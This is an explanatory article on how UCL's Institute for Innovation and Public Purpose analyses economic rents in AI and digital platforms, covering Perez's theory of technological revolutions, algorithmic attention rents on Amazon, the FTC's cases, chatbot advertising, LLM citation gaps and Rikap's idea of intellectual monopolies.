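# The UCL Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose on AI, market power and economic rents

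## The institute and its economics of rent and innovation

The Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose (IIPP) is a research and teaching institute at University College London (UCL). The economist Mariana Mazzucato founded it in 2017 to study how governments can steer innovation towards public goals. Its researchers write about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly as economists, asking who creates the value in AI, who captures it, and what the state should ask in return for its support. They draw on the old idea of economic rent and on a theory of how new technologies spread through an economy.

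### People and funding

The UCL Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose (IIPP) is part of the Bartlett, UCL's Faculty of the Built Environment, according to its public profile, so it is outside the university's economics department. *UCL Institute of Innovation and Public Purpose*, a page on Mariana Mazzucato's website, lists four research themes: rethinking value, shaping innovation, transforming institutions and directing finance. The institute teaches an undergraduate module, a PhD programme and a master's degree, which the course directory Prospects lists as an MPA in Innovation, Public Policy and Public Value.

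Mazzucato founded the institute and still directs it, according to her website, and she had a meeting scheduled with her IIPP team on the day Dugmore (2026) interviewed her for *Mariana Mazzucato, rockstar economist*. Rainer Kattel is deputy director and a professor of innovation and public governance, according to his Project Syndicate author page, *Rainer Kattel*. Cecilia Rikap, an economist at the institute, studies firms whose power comes from lasting control of knowledge and data. Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan-British scholar of technological change, is an honorary professor there and sits on its advisory board, as Lebdioui (2025) notes in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*.

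Two affiliates, Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly, did much of the work on digital platforms. Strauss, an economist, led the digital economy team, with Mariana Mazzucato as principal investigator. O'Reilly, a visiting professor of practice, founded the technology publisher O'Reilly Media and is a partner in a venture capital firm, so he has a stake in the industry he criticises. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that eBay's founder set up, funded the team's research, according to the speakers' biographies for Cambridge University Press's online discussion *Algorithmic Rents* (2024). *Digital*, a page on Mazzucato's website, lists Codevelop as a funder of a project on the public value of data infrastructure.

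### Economic rent and value extraction

Economic rent is income above what a competitive market would pay, earned by controlling something scarce rather than by producing more. Suppose a ferry crossing costs £4 per passenger, including crew, fuel and an ordinary return on the boat. If anyone could land on the far bank, competition would keep the fare near £4. But one family owns the only landing stage, runs the only ferry and charges £10. The family therefore collects £6 of rent on each fare, or £6,000 a week from 1,000 passengers.

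If the bank is open to all, an operator can still earn a surplus by designing a hull that cuts her cost to £2.50. The fare stays at £4 for a while because her rivals still need that much, so she keeps £1.50 on every passenger. Then the rivals copy the hull, the fare gradually falls to £2.50 and her surplus disappears. The economist Joseph Schumpeter saw this kind of temporary profit as the innovator's reward. Passengers end up with a cheaper crossing, whereas the landing stage brings them no such benefit and rivals cannot compete away the £6 it earns.

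Real cases often mix the two. O'Reilly (2024), in *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents*, gives the example of a patented drug. The patent lets the maker charge a high price, and generic versions bring the price down when the patent expires. The drop in price indicates the size of the rent but probably overstates it, since the generic manufacturers never had to pay for the research or for the candidate drugs that failed.

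Mazzucato and her colleague Josh Ryan-Collins, whom O'Reilly quotes, define rent as any reward larger than the recipient's "contribution to value creation". The excess can come from a scarce asset, from monopoly, or from policies that favour one group. Mazzucato calls collecting it value extraction, which means gaining income by moving existing value to oneself. The designer of the hull has created value, while the owner of the landing stage has extracted it. Mazzucato argues that the classical economists Adam Smith, David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill would have recognised the landing stage case at once, because they lived among landlords and thought of rent as a persistent source of inequality. Later economists tended to treat rent as an aberration that competition removes.

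The definition's weakness is that someone has to measure "contribution". The easy way is to use a competitive price, such as the £4 ferry fare or the price of the generic drug. A search engine that charges its users nothing has no such price for comparison, so anyone who accuses it of extraction must first find another benchmark. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato later looked for one in the platforms' ranking algorithms.

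Mazzucato's view of the state, which the institute calls market shaping, follows from this. It holds that markets result from what firms, governments and others do, so governments should help set their direction as well as correct their failures. The synopsis on her website for her 2026 book, *The Common Good Economy*, says that governments should shape markets "from the outset" and stop patching them afterwards.

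### Perez's technological revolutions

Whether a large profit is a passing reward or a lasting rent depends partly on timing, and Perez has the institute's most developed account of it. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), she repeats the definition of a technological revolution from her 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. A technological revolution is a cluster of closely related technologies, products and industries that can transform a whole economy and drive its growth for decades. It usually brings a cheap input that every sector uses and a new infrastructure. She counts five: the industrial revolution from the 1770s; steam and railways from the 1830s; steel, electricity and heavy engineering from the 1870s; oil, cars and mass production from the 1910s; and information and communications technology (ICT) from the 1970s.

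Each revolution begins, as Perez explained to Lebdioui, when the industries of the previous one mature at about the same time. They run out of ways to raise productivity or find new customers, profits come under pressure, and firms search hard for something radically new. Perez reads the stagnation and inflation of the 1970s this way. The new revolution then goes through four steps:

1. Installation. Finance leads and the state stands back. Investors pay for experiments with the new technologies, older industries modernise or die, and many workers lose their jobs and the value of their skills.
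2. Bubble and crash. Speculation outruns what the technology can yet earn. John Thornhill, a Financial Times columnist who draws on Perez in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), points out that such bubbles often pay for railways or power grids that prove useful later. For the ICT revolution Perez names the crashes of 2000 and 2008.
3. Turning point. A recession follows, as in the 1890s and 1930s, or a stretch of slow and uneven growth, as in Britain in the late 1840s. People who have lost their future turn to populists, and governments come under pressure to rebuild institutions.
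4. Deployment. Productive investment takes over from speculation, the state gives it a direction, and the gains reach far more people. Perez calls these periods golden ages. In the one after the Second World War, mass production needed mass consumption, and strong unions, the welfare state and home ownership supplied it.

The whole run takes 50 to 60 years, according to Technology Magazine's *What Is Carlota Perez's Deployment Framework?* (2026).

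Perez argues that the last step does not happen automatically. She says Schumpeter saw upswings and downswings as happening inside the market and missed the state's role in bringing about the good times. In research for a new book, she has identified three kinds of market-shaping action that governments took before each golden age. They set a direction and equipped themselves to pursue it. They restrained monopolies and pushed finance back towards production. They also reversed the rise in inequality through welfare, education and public infrastructure.

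### Where Perez places AI

Perez sees AI as a possible third leap within the ICT revolution, after the microprocessor in the 1970s and the internet in the 1990s, rather than as a sixth revolution. She places it there because AI depends on the internet, which depends on cheap and powerful microprocessors. She considers AI "almost certainly" a revolutionary technology, but argues that no single technology can be a technological revolution.

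Perez's closest parallel to AI is plastics. In the 1930s synthetic materials entered every industry from textiles to construction, displaced many skills and ruined several countries that exported natural materials, but they still belonged to the age of oil and mass production. She also compares AI to Bessemer steel, which appeared in the 1860s as an improvement to railways and engines, before steel became a key material of the next technological revolution. Perez thinks AI could likewise prepare the way for a later revolution, in combination with biotechnology and new materials.

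She has held to this view. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) recalls that when he asked her some years earlier whether AI had started a sixth revolution, she answered that it continued the ICT and internet one. In October 2025 she still called AI the "latest addition" to the information revolution.

On Perez's account, the state should make room for experiments early in a technological revolution and protect the people they harm. After the turning point, it should step in and tilt investment towards social goals. By the same reasoning, the state should direct investment now if AI belongs to a revolution already five decades old, but be more patient with finance if AI starts a new one.

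A government that wants to use the theory has to know which phase it is in, and the main objection is that people can identify the phases only afterwards. Perez's statements support this objection. In a February 2011 talk in Milan, summarised in *Interviews and Podcasts* on her website, she said that the financial overinvestment was over and the turning point was under way. By 2022 she was writing for IIPP about why the installation period had lasted so long. The entry in *Articles and Blogs*, on the same website, mentions six reasons, the main ones being China and a global financial sector detached from production. In 2024 she described the world as being on "the threshold of a golden age". A year later she told Thornhill, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," and he put AI in the manic installation phase.

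Perez concedes part of this. She told Lebdioui that both the installation period and the turning point had been the longest yet. She dates the current age from 1971, so a run of 50 to 60 years would end between 2021 and 2031, with the golden age still to come. Her dates for the older cases are also imprecise. A golden age is supposed to come after the turning point, but she dates the Belle Époque, one of her golden ages, from 1871 to 1914, which includes the 1890s recession she treats as a turning point. She may be using the customary dates.

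An American Affairs essay in the same tradition instead treats the ICT wave as exhausted and looks for a new package of general-purpose technologies to follow it. Perez's case for placing AI within the ICT revolution is stronger than her timetable, because anyone can check today that AI runs on chips and networks and draws on the same skills as the rest of computing. But she also counts new infrastructure as a mark of a revolution, and Thornhill thinks the AI build-out is probably the biggest and fastest rollout of a general-purpose technology in history. Perez's criteria do not settle whether AI data centres extend the internet or amount to something new.

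### Rising tide and robber baron rents

O'Reilly describes a similar pattern within single markets. He distinguishes "rising tide rents", which benefit society as a whole because they encourage innovation and open new markets, from "robber baron rents", which go disproportionately to those with power. Which kind a firm collects depends on the market's stage of growth. While a market expands, the leader can take an outsized share of the profit and still leave its suppliers, and even its competitors, better off. When growth slows, investors still expect it to continue, so executives with large stock options have a strong incentive to take more from existing users and suppliers.

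O'Reilly's main evidence comes from the internet. The share of American adults online rose from about 60% in 2000 to nearly 80% in 2011, then levelled off at 83% in 2013 and 2014. From around 2011, he writes, Google's advertisements gradually came to dominate its organic results, which it ranks by relevance and without payment. At Amazon, revenue from online sales was 9% higher in the last quarter of 2023 than a year earlier, while fees from outside sellers grew by 20% and advertising revenue by 27%. The timing fits his account but does not prove it, since advertising may also grow quickly because it is a newer and better product, and his evidence covers only a handful of companies.

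Perez places AI late in a revolution, while O'Reilly described OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 as firms in the early, generous stage of a cycle. The two views are compatible because O'Reilly's cycles are shorter. Personal computers and the web, two of his earlier examples, both fit inside Perez's single ICT revolution.

O'Reilly expects that a company which extracts too much must go back to creating value or lose ground to newcomers, and he points to the decline of IBM's mainframe monopoly and of Microsoft's hold on the personal computer. Mazzucato (2019) had compared the platforms with seventeenth-century landowners and with the robber barons of oil. If the comparison with landowners holds, extraction could last longer, because landowners did not lose their land to new competitors. O'Reilly does not rely on competition alone, and he also wants AI companies to disclose how they run their business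 before the market consolidates.

### From platforms to AI

The institute came to AI through its work on platforms. In *Public Value and Platform Governance*, Mazzucato, Entsminger and Kattel (2020) used economic rent to investigate how platforms create and extract value, and named two forms of it. "Network monopoly rents" come from network effects. A service becomes more useful as more people join, so users find it hard to leave for a smaller rival. "Algorithmic rents" come from control over the software that decides what users see. They wanted the distinction to help regulators target their investigations. It matters in practice because a rule that lets people take their data and contacts to a competitor weakens a network monopoly but does not change how an algorithm treats the users who stay.

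In 2022 an institute working paper on governing AI in the public interest extended the argument to AI. Ryan-Collins, Dhondt and colleagues (2022) continued the work on platforms in *Value Creation and Extraction in the Platform Economy*, with funding from the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme. From 2023 O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato developed the idea of algorithmic rents into a theory of attention and tested it on Amazon.

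O'Reilly's 2024 essay joins the two lines of work. He argues that the debate about AI risk dwells on whether systems will escape human control, or on harms such as bias and misinformation, when many of the most pressing risks lie in companies' financial aims. This claim ranks some risks above others, but the theory of rent offers no way to weigh an economic harm against a technical one. He and Strauss have since pursued the argument at the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) in New York. The SSRC's *Working Papers* page lists their 2025 studies of AI training data and AI search under its own AI Disclosures Project, separately from the earlier papers they wrote with Mazzucato at IIPP.

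## How platforms turn attention into rent, and the test on Amazon

O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato published their theory of algorithmic attention rents as an IIPP working paper in 2023 and in the journal Data & Policy in 2024. An algorithmic attention rent is the gain a platform makes by steering users to results worse than the best its algorithm could give them. The theory concerns aggregators, platforms such as Google, Amazon and Facebook that collect what many suppliers offer and rank it for users. The authors focus on platforms that earn money from advertising, but they think the theory also applies to other online businesses.

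### How attention becomes rent

The theory starts from the economist Herbert Simon's 1970 remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Strauss (2024) applied it to online shopping in *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*, a talk at a competition law conference. Amazon lists hundreds of millions of products, and no shopper can compare more than a few, so shoppers rely on the site's algorithm for a shortlist. Simon had similarly expected intelligent programs to do most of the filtering.

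People also trust the order of the list. They tend to click on whatever is most prominent, regardless of its quality, which is called position bias. Strauss cites a finding that people spend 57% of their viewing time on what they can see without scrolling. Trusting the order is sensible as long as the platform ranks by relevance, because the first result is usually good and looking further takes time. Simon called this satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough.

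The platform can sell the places where people habitually click. Once growth slows and it turns from what O'Reilly calls rising tide rents to robber baron rents, it starts to put paid results there. Users then spend time scrolling past these results, or accept them and get something worse. Sellers have to pay for a high place that they used to earn with a good product.

Suppose 1,000 people search a shopping site for a kettle. The algorithm puts a well-reviewed £25 kettle first, and 300 people click on it. The site then sells the first place to the maker of a £29 kettle with poorer reviews, who pays 80p a click. If 300 people still click on whatever comes first, the site earns £240 and those shoppers are led to a worse kettle. The maker of the £25 kettle has lost visitors, so she bids for the first place and wins it at 81p a click. Shoppers again see the £25 kettle first, but the site now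 earns £243 from a seller who used to get those clicks for free. She may eventually raise her price to cover the cost.

The writer Cory Doctorow, who popularised the word "enshittification" for the way platforms get worse as they mature, soon wrote about the theory. His post, *Big Tech's "attention rents"* (Doctorow, 2023), is subtitled "Enshittification comes out of the barrel of an algorithm".

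### The platform's own ranking as the benchmark

O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato use the platform's organic ranking as their benchmark because a free service has no competitive price. The platform has already ranked the results by how well they suit the search, so the difference between that ranking and the one shown on the screen indicates how much quality it has given up for money.

This emphasis separates the theory from "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economy in which companies collect data on people's behaviour to predict and influence it. Zuboff focuses on data collection, whereas O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato care most about what the platform then shows people. An online shop could collect an attention rent without keeping any customer records, by selling the top of the page, and would collect none if it used even extensive records only to improve its results.

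Strauss suggests several questions for an investigator who wants to apply the benchmark:

- Has it become harder for users to find what they are looking for?
- Do the results match the search, given what is available on the site?
- Can users influence the ranking?
- Has the choice narrowed, or does the same product appear more than once?

An outsider can answer some of these questions by looking at what the platform shows on screen. Others require the platform's own operating metrics, such as the share of clicks that go to ads, so the authors want platforms to disclose those metrics.

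The benchmark assumes that the organic ranking is right. The platform controls that ranking as well as the ads, so if it lets the ranking deteriorate, the measured distance shrinks while users get worse results. The benchmark can also miss rent, as in the kettle example. Once the maker of the better kettle has bought back her place, the top of the page matches the organic ranking again, and comparing the two lists would show no rent even though she is paying £243. An investigator would therefore have to look at payments as well as rankings.

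### "Behind the Clicks"

In *Behind the Clicks*, Rock, Strauss and colleagues (2023) tested the theory on Amazon Marketplace. They collected the results of more than 2,000 product searches and identified the three most-clicked products in each. They estimated how well a product's price, quality and position on the screen predicted its clicks. They adjusted position for prominence, because a large listing at the top of a page attracts more attention than a small one in the same row.

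The later version, published in Information Economics and Policy, reports that among the most-clicked products, ads were on average 17% more expensive and one-third less relevant than their organic counterparts. Ads typically filled four of the five most prominent places, where users were less sensitive to relevance and price than they were further down.

In the working paper, Rock and colleagues had stated this last finding more strongly, reporting that neither lower relevance nor a higher price significantly changed what people clicked in the top five places. The journal version reports only that people were less sensitive to relevance and price there, and it finds that both relevance and prominence strongly predict clicks across the page. This evidence suggests that Amazon has considerable but limited room to steer its shoppers.

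The study's design limits what its results can prove. Its data cover only the three most-clicked products, so it misses ads that appeared at the top but drew few clicks, along with the shoppers who ignored them. The researchers also ran no experiment, such as swapping two products' positions. Sellers may bid most for searches where their product already appeals to people, in which case some clicks that seem to come from position really come from demand. And shoppers who click on a product don't necessarily buy it.

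Separate evidence from Yu (2024), an economist then at Stanford, fills part of this gap. In *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, Yu followed products on Amazon as their organic rank changed daily and found that position affected sales. This is a better test of position bias because it compares each product with itself. Yu also found that the top sponsored products cost 16% more than their organic counterparts, close to the figure in "Behind the Clicks".

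### Is competition a click away?

*Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* (Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato, 2024) applies the argument to US competition law. It opposes the doctrine that a platform cannot keep showing inferior results, because "competition is just a click away" and dissatisfied users will leave. Strauss quotes the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who argues that monopoly "is not realistically possible" if buyers can switch quickly and at no cost. His example is a shopper who bought dish detergent from a large online seller last month and can buy it anywhere today.

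Economists have long doubted this kind of reasoning. George Stigler argued in 1961 that searching is relatively cheap and that advertising makes it cheaper. Steven Salop replied in 1976 that if information is costly, even small firms with perfectly rational customers gain some power over prices. In a 1992 case about Kodak's copiers, the US Supreme Court accepted that buyers' lack of information could help give a manufacturer market power.

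Strauss and colleagues argue that the problem on Amazon is too much information, whereas Salop worried about too little. A shopper who relies on the ranking does not learn that a better offer was further down, so she has no reason to leave. They call a platform dominant when it can "disregard the full information content of its ecosystem and still profit". Such a platform knows which product suits the shopper but makes more money by showing her another one. The usual test of market power is whether a firm could profitably raise its price, but theirs is whether it could profitably lower the quality of its results.

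The argument is convincing about small losses of quality, which users would hardly notice. It is weaker as a test of dominance, because much smaller platforms sell the same kind of placement. In 2023 advertising brought in $3.4 billion at Walmart and nearly 30% of revenue at the grocery service Instacart, according to Yu. Either each of these firms has power over the people already on its site, or sponsored results are a normal part of running an online shop. Strauss concedes some of this. He doubts that more competition would cure many of the harms, and looks to consumer protection and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair methods of competition. He is also unsure whether excessive advertising is always anti-competitive.

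### Do ads carry information?

Any ad that changed a perfect organic ranking would make the results worse, but Amazon says its ranking is not perfect. According to Amazon (2026), its early search results favoured products with many reviews and high click rates, which hid newer and sometimes more helpful products. In its example, people who searched for a phone cable saw cables that had sold well for years, and ads introduced them to portable chargers. Amazon has an obvious interest in saying this, but Yu's data are consistent with it. Top sponsored products had been on the site for less time than top organic ones and had 83% fewer reviews.

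Yu built a model to weigh this benefit against the costs. The data came from 3,237 popular search terms, which Yu checked six times a day for two months in 2022. The model runs in three steps:

1. Amazon sets its commission, the percentage of each sale that it keeps.
2. Sellers choose their prices and bid for ads.
3. Shoppers read down the page to some point and buy what they like best among the products they have seen. The median shopper looks no further than the 28th of 60 places.

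Yu then used the model to simulate replacing every ad with an organic listing. In one version Amazon keeps its current commission, and in the other it resets the commission to its own advantage. Consumer surplus in the table is the value buyers get beyond the price they pay.

| Effect of removing all ads | Commission stays at 15.6% | Amazon resets it to 20.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | +12.6% | −4.3% |
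| Seller profits | +14.1% | −8.4% |
| Amazon's revenue | −14.8% | about −7% |

The reversal happens because the two charges interact. While Amazon sells ads, a high commission reduces its ad revenue, because sellers with thin margins bid less for ads. Without ads, Amazon no longer has that reason to keep the commission low and would raise it. On a $20 product it would take $4.06 instead of $3.12.

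These results are evidence against the claim that ads are pure rent. Ads partly correct the organic ranking, mainly in markets with newer or more varied products, where that ranking is a poor guide to what people want. In those markets, the distance from the organic ranking therefore overstates the rent. But the effect of ads varies widely between markets. Even after Amazon resets its commission, shoppers in nearly 40% of markets would be better off without ads.

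O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato could fairly reply that the first column supports them. If the commission stays fixed, removing ads benefits both buyers and sellers, because sponsored products are on average less useful than the ones they displace and sellers pass the cost of ads on in their prices. They could add that in the second column Amazon can raise its commission by almost a third and still make money, as one would expect of a firm with market power. On that reading, removing ads moves the rent into the commission, and a regulator would have to watch both.

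They would also dispute Yu's assumption that shoppers can judge a product's quality accurately, which the model relies on to infer quality from what people buy. According to the theory of attention rents, shoppers can't. If people buy a product because it is at the top, the model wrongly attributes those sales to its quality. Yu acknowledges the problem and reports that the findings hold up, at least qualitatively, when the assumption is partly relaxed. Other simplifications may bias the results against Amazon. For example, the model leaves out the relevance scores that Amazon uses to choose ads, so it may understate how useful the ads are.

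The two sides are closer on policy than this dispute suggests. Yu finds that buyers and sellers would both do best with some ads but fewer than Amazon shows now, and prefers a cap to a ban. The journal version of "Behind the Clicks" also suggests moderating excessive advertising. Yu's model therefore gives more support to the complaint that Amazon shows too many ads than to the idea that the ads themselves are a rent.

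### The cases against Amazon

Two US lawsuits address some of the same issues. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, and a group of states brought the first in September 2023. The FTC (2023) accused Amazon of stopping current competitors from growing and new ones from emerging. In a passage that Yu quotes, it made an allegation very close to the theory, that Amazon replaces "relevant, organic search results with paid advertisements" and deliberately increases the number of "junk ads".

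Pricing rules are more prominent in the latest filings. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that the FTC and the states say these rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Until 2019 Amazon's contracts barred sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere. The FTC also says that since 2015 Amazon has disqualified a seller's offer from the Buy Box, the main route to a sale on a product page, if it finds the product cheaper on another site. Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust. The Buy Box allegation also concerns control over what shoppers see, but here Amazon allegedly uses that control to deter lower prices on other sites rather than selling it.

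Judge John H. Chun is due to hear the case in Seattle without a jury from 29 March 2027. Amazon and the FTC argued in October 2026 over whether to keep that date, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, but it had not changed by the end of November. Rhodes notes that the trial may be limited to the pricing rules or cover Amazon's marketplace practices more broadly, so the court may never rule on the junk ads.

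The FTC and 22 states filed the second suit, a consumer protection case about ad prices, on 31 August 2026. Amazon had told advertisers for years that it ran second-price auctions, in which the winner pays about one cent more than the next-highest bid. The FTC alleges that from 2019 Amazon secretly added a surcharge, which its staff called a "soft reserve price". The alleged overcharge is more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*.

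PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, describes an exchange from the complaint. In February 2024 the head of a company that advertised on Amazon asked Amazon whether he would pay $5 if he bid $5 and his rivals bid between $1.50 and $2. Amazon's head of advertising replied that the price generally depended on the next lowest bid, so he bid $5 on every search term. In a second-price auction he would have paid about $2.01 a click. The FTC alleges that the surcharge let Amazon charge anything up to the full $5. Advertisers paid their full bid on 4% of clicks in the autumn of 2020 and on about 80% by 2024.

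Amazon answers that the average price of a click on these ads stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024, and that advertisers saved over $8 billion because it ranks ads by relevance as well as by bid. PPC Land points out that Amazon compares its prices with those of an imaginary auction that ranks ads by bid alone, while the FTC compares them with the second price that Amazon's own auction calculated. Both sets of figures could be correct, but only the FTC's comparison tests what Amazon told advertisers. Amazon also reports that average winning bids halved over roughly the same period. If bids halved and the price of a click did not fall, advertisers paid a larger share of their bids, as the FTC alleges.

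Overcharging advertisers is a different wrong from degrading search results, because a hidden surcharge can raise a seller's bill without changing the page. If the FTC wins, it will have shown that Amazon used its control of an algorithm to take more from sellers, but not that shoppers saw worse products. The FTC's chairman says that advertisers largely passed the cost on to consumers, while Amazon says the complaint contains no evidence of higher consumer prices. The FTC's announcement of the suit cites no academic work, by the institute or anyone else.

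Amazon estimates that shoppers are 58% more likely to see ads for products they would consider than if it ranked ads by bid alone. This estimate does not settle the question of quality either, because it compares two ways of ranking ads, whereas the theory of attention rents compares ads with the organic results they displace.

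## Who controls AI and who profits from it

On Amazon, sellers pay for a better place in a list of results. A chatbot replaces the list with a written answer, so readers may never visit the websites behind it. In their 2023 paper on attention rents, O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato noted that chatbots sent no traffic to their sources and carried no advertising yet, and predicted that the companies behind them would start looking for rents. Their colleague Cecilia Rikap locates the rents in cloud computing, arguing that Amazon, Microsoft and Google gain most from AI because they own the largest clouds, meaning the data centres and software that other firms rent over the internet.

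### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and had more than 100,000 advertisers by October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at $1 billion a year on 31 August, and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports a rate of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November. Both figures scale recent sales up to a full year, so the $3 billion figure reflects a holiday peak. The rate before the holidays was $2 billion.

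Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's income. Even $3 billion a year is only $750 million a quarter, whereas the company took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). In late August, some ad agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that the ads did not perform, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

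OpenAI's system chooses an ad by interpreting the whole conversation and running an auction, then places the sponsored result, as Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. A separate system writes the answer, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). In ChatGPT, the answer replaces the organic results of a search engine. OpenAI may be earning ordinary advertising income if the ads do not affect the answer. It would collect an attention rent if ads crowded out the answer or if the answer began to favour advertisers.

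Outsiders would struggle to detect a biased answer. Researchers can use Amazon's organic listings as a benchmark, but nobody outside OpenAI can see what ChatGPT would have written if no advertiser were paying.

### Reading without citing

AI companies can also gain from the websites their chatbots read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of those websites the chatbots credit. The Social Science Research Council published the study, and O'Reilly is one of its authors. The study used 13,929 answers from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question. The answers date from March and April 2025 and come from 11 models: four versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, five of Perplexity's Sonar, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro.

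For each answer, the researchers counted the relevant pages in the model's search log and subtracted the number of pages it cited. They call the difference the attribution gap. A model that reads ten relevant pages and cites five has a gap of five.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages read | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
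| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Answers with no recorded search | 24% | 34% | 2% |

Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. Sonar read about ten relevant pages per question and cited three to four, according to the study's abstract, though the median in the study's table is five. OpenAI's logs leave out pages that GPT-4o did not cite, which is probably the only reason the model seems to cite nearly everything it read. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages that did not appear in its logs.

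The researchers also estimated how many pages each model would leave uncited when answering a typical question about current affairs, by multiplying the chance that it left any out by the likely number. Gemini had a 70% chance of leaving pages uncited and left out about 4.3 when it did, for an average of 3.0. Sonar almost always left some out, but fewer at a time, for an average of 3.1.

Companies could apparently get their models to cite more of the pages they read if they wanted to. When two models answered the same question, each extra page a model read added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations, depending on the model. Versions of one company's model differed from each other more than the companies did.

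Reading pages without citing them is not by itself proof of rent. The study contains no data on income, prices or visits to websites. It counts every page in a log as relevant, though some pages may only repeat others. Some publishers may also have licensed their content. The answers came through the companies' developer interfaces, and the consumer apps may display sources differently. The figures describe the spring of 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models.

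Strauss and colleagues call the gap "ecosystem exploitation". They adapt a definition from the classical economists, for whom an owner exploits an input by keeping the difference between what it costs and what it adds to the product's value. To apply this definition properly, they would need to know how much each page added to an answer's value and how much revenue the answer brought in. They also count answers written without any search as exploitation, because the model then relies on its training data. The term therefore applies whether or not a chatbot searches the web, so it explains little about who loses what.

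The case for rent is stronger where the two sources of income overlap. The gap was 76% larger for shopping and other commercial questions, which suit advertising. If a chatbot drew its advice on kettles from review sites but sent them no readers, and its owner sold an ad next to the answer, the owner would earn money from the reviewers' unpaid work. The reviewers might then stop writing, which would eventually make the chatbot worse.

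### How an intellectual monopoly works

Rikap makes a similar argument about researchers and start-ups. She calls Amazon, Microsoft and Google intellectual monopolies because their power rests on lasting control of knowledge and data that others helped to produce. An innovator usually loses its extra profit once rivals copy it, but an intellectual monopoly keeps that profit because it has its next innovation ready before rivals have finished copying the last one. Secrecy, patents and a constant supply of new data help it to stay ahead.

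Her account of how this works has five steps:

1. A company makes a breakthrough with its own staff. It uses the profit to innovate again before others catch up.
2. It then shares out the research. Universities, start-ups and open-source programmers take on parts of it, along with much of the risk of failure.
3. It funds and hosts these partners. Part of the money often comes as cloud credits, which a start-up can spend only on the investor's own cloud.
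4. It steers their work. An investor can talk directly to the founders, and a company whose staff help to run the main conferences can influence what researchers regard as important.
5. It combines the results and keeps most of the return. Each partner knows its own part, but only the leading company sees how the parts fit together. As the owner of the cloud, it can also notice when a customer suddenly needs more computing, and then invest in that business, buy it or copy it.

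The first two steps come from her study of Amazon. Much of the rest comes from *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, her 2024 report for the British think tank Common Wealth. The report's main example is OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, partly as cloud credits, and OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft got early access to the technology behind ChatGPT and turned the computing set-up it had built for OpenAI into a product for other customers.

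Rikap describes OpenAI as a Microsoft "satellite". She cites the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft offered him a job, and he returned to OpenAI. The episode also suggests that Microsoft's control had limits, since the company had not stopped the board from firing him.

### Papers, patents and start-ups

Rikap (2022), in *Amazon*, tests the theory by mapping who works with whom. She collected Amazon's scientific papers up to 2018 and its patents up to February 2018, then mapped the 50 organisations that appeared most often on the papers, including Amazon. Her measure gives more weight to pairs that publish together often relative to their other links, so occasional partners count for less. The map also shows which organisations link others. For example, the University of Maryland connects Amazon to Korea University, which in turn connects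 to the University of Pennsylvania.

Amazon had published with almost 600 organisations, but it co-owned only 13 of its 10,243 patents with other companies and none with the universities it had published with. About a third of the patents had individuals as co-owners, and the most frequent of these were current or former staff of Amazon or of firms it had bought. Rikap concludes that Amazon turns jointly produced knowledge into private property.

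Her data do not establish that, because she did not trace any patent back to a joint paper. Amazon's output peaked at 121 papers in 2017, far too few to account for most of its patents. Competitors can also read a published paper, and the universities may have received money or data in return. The study does show that Amazon often shares research but rarely shares formal ownership.

Her evidence of influence is stronger for AI research. She examined presentations at 14 leading AI conferences and found about 100 universities and public institutes with researchers who also worked for Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft. Google and Microsoft were the most important go-betweens in the network for 2018 to 2020. In 2022, Google had nine of the 39 members of the organising committee of NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference. Independent work also suggests influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers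 Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten conferences between 1998 and 2022. It found that other researchers cite the funded papers more, though good research and ample computing power could explain this as well as steering by the companies could.

A company can lead a network of AI researchers for years without earning an obvious rent from it. In *Varieties of corporate innovation systems*, Rikap (2024) compares the AI strategies of four companies and labels Google's "university" because Google concentrates on fundamental research and is central to the field. She found that this was "not translating into clear business advantages".

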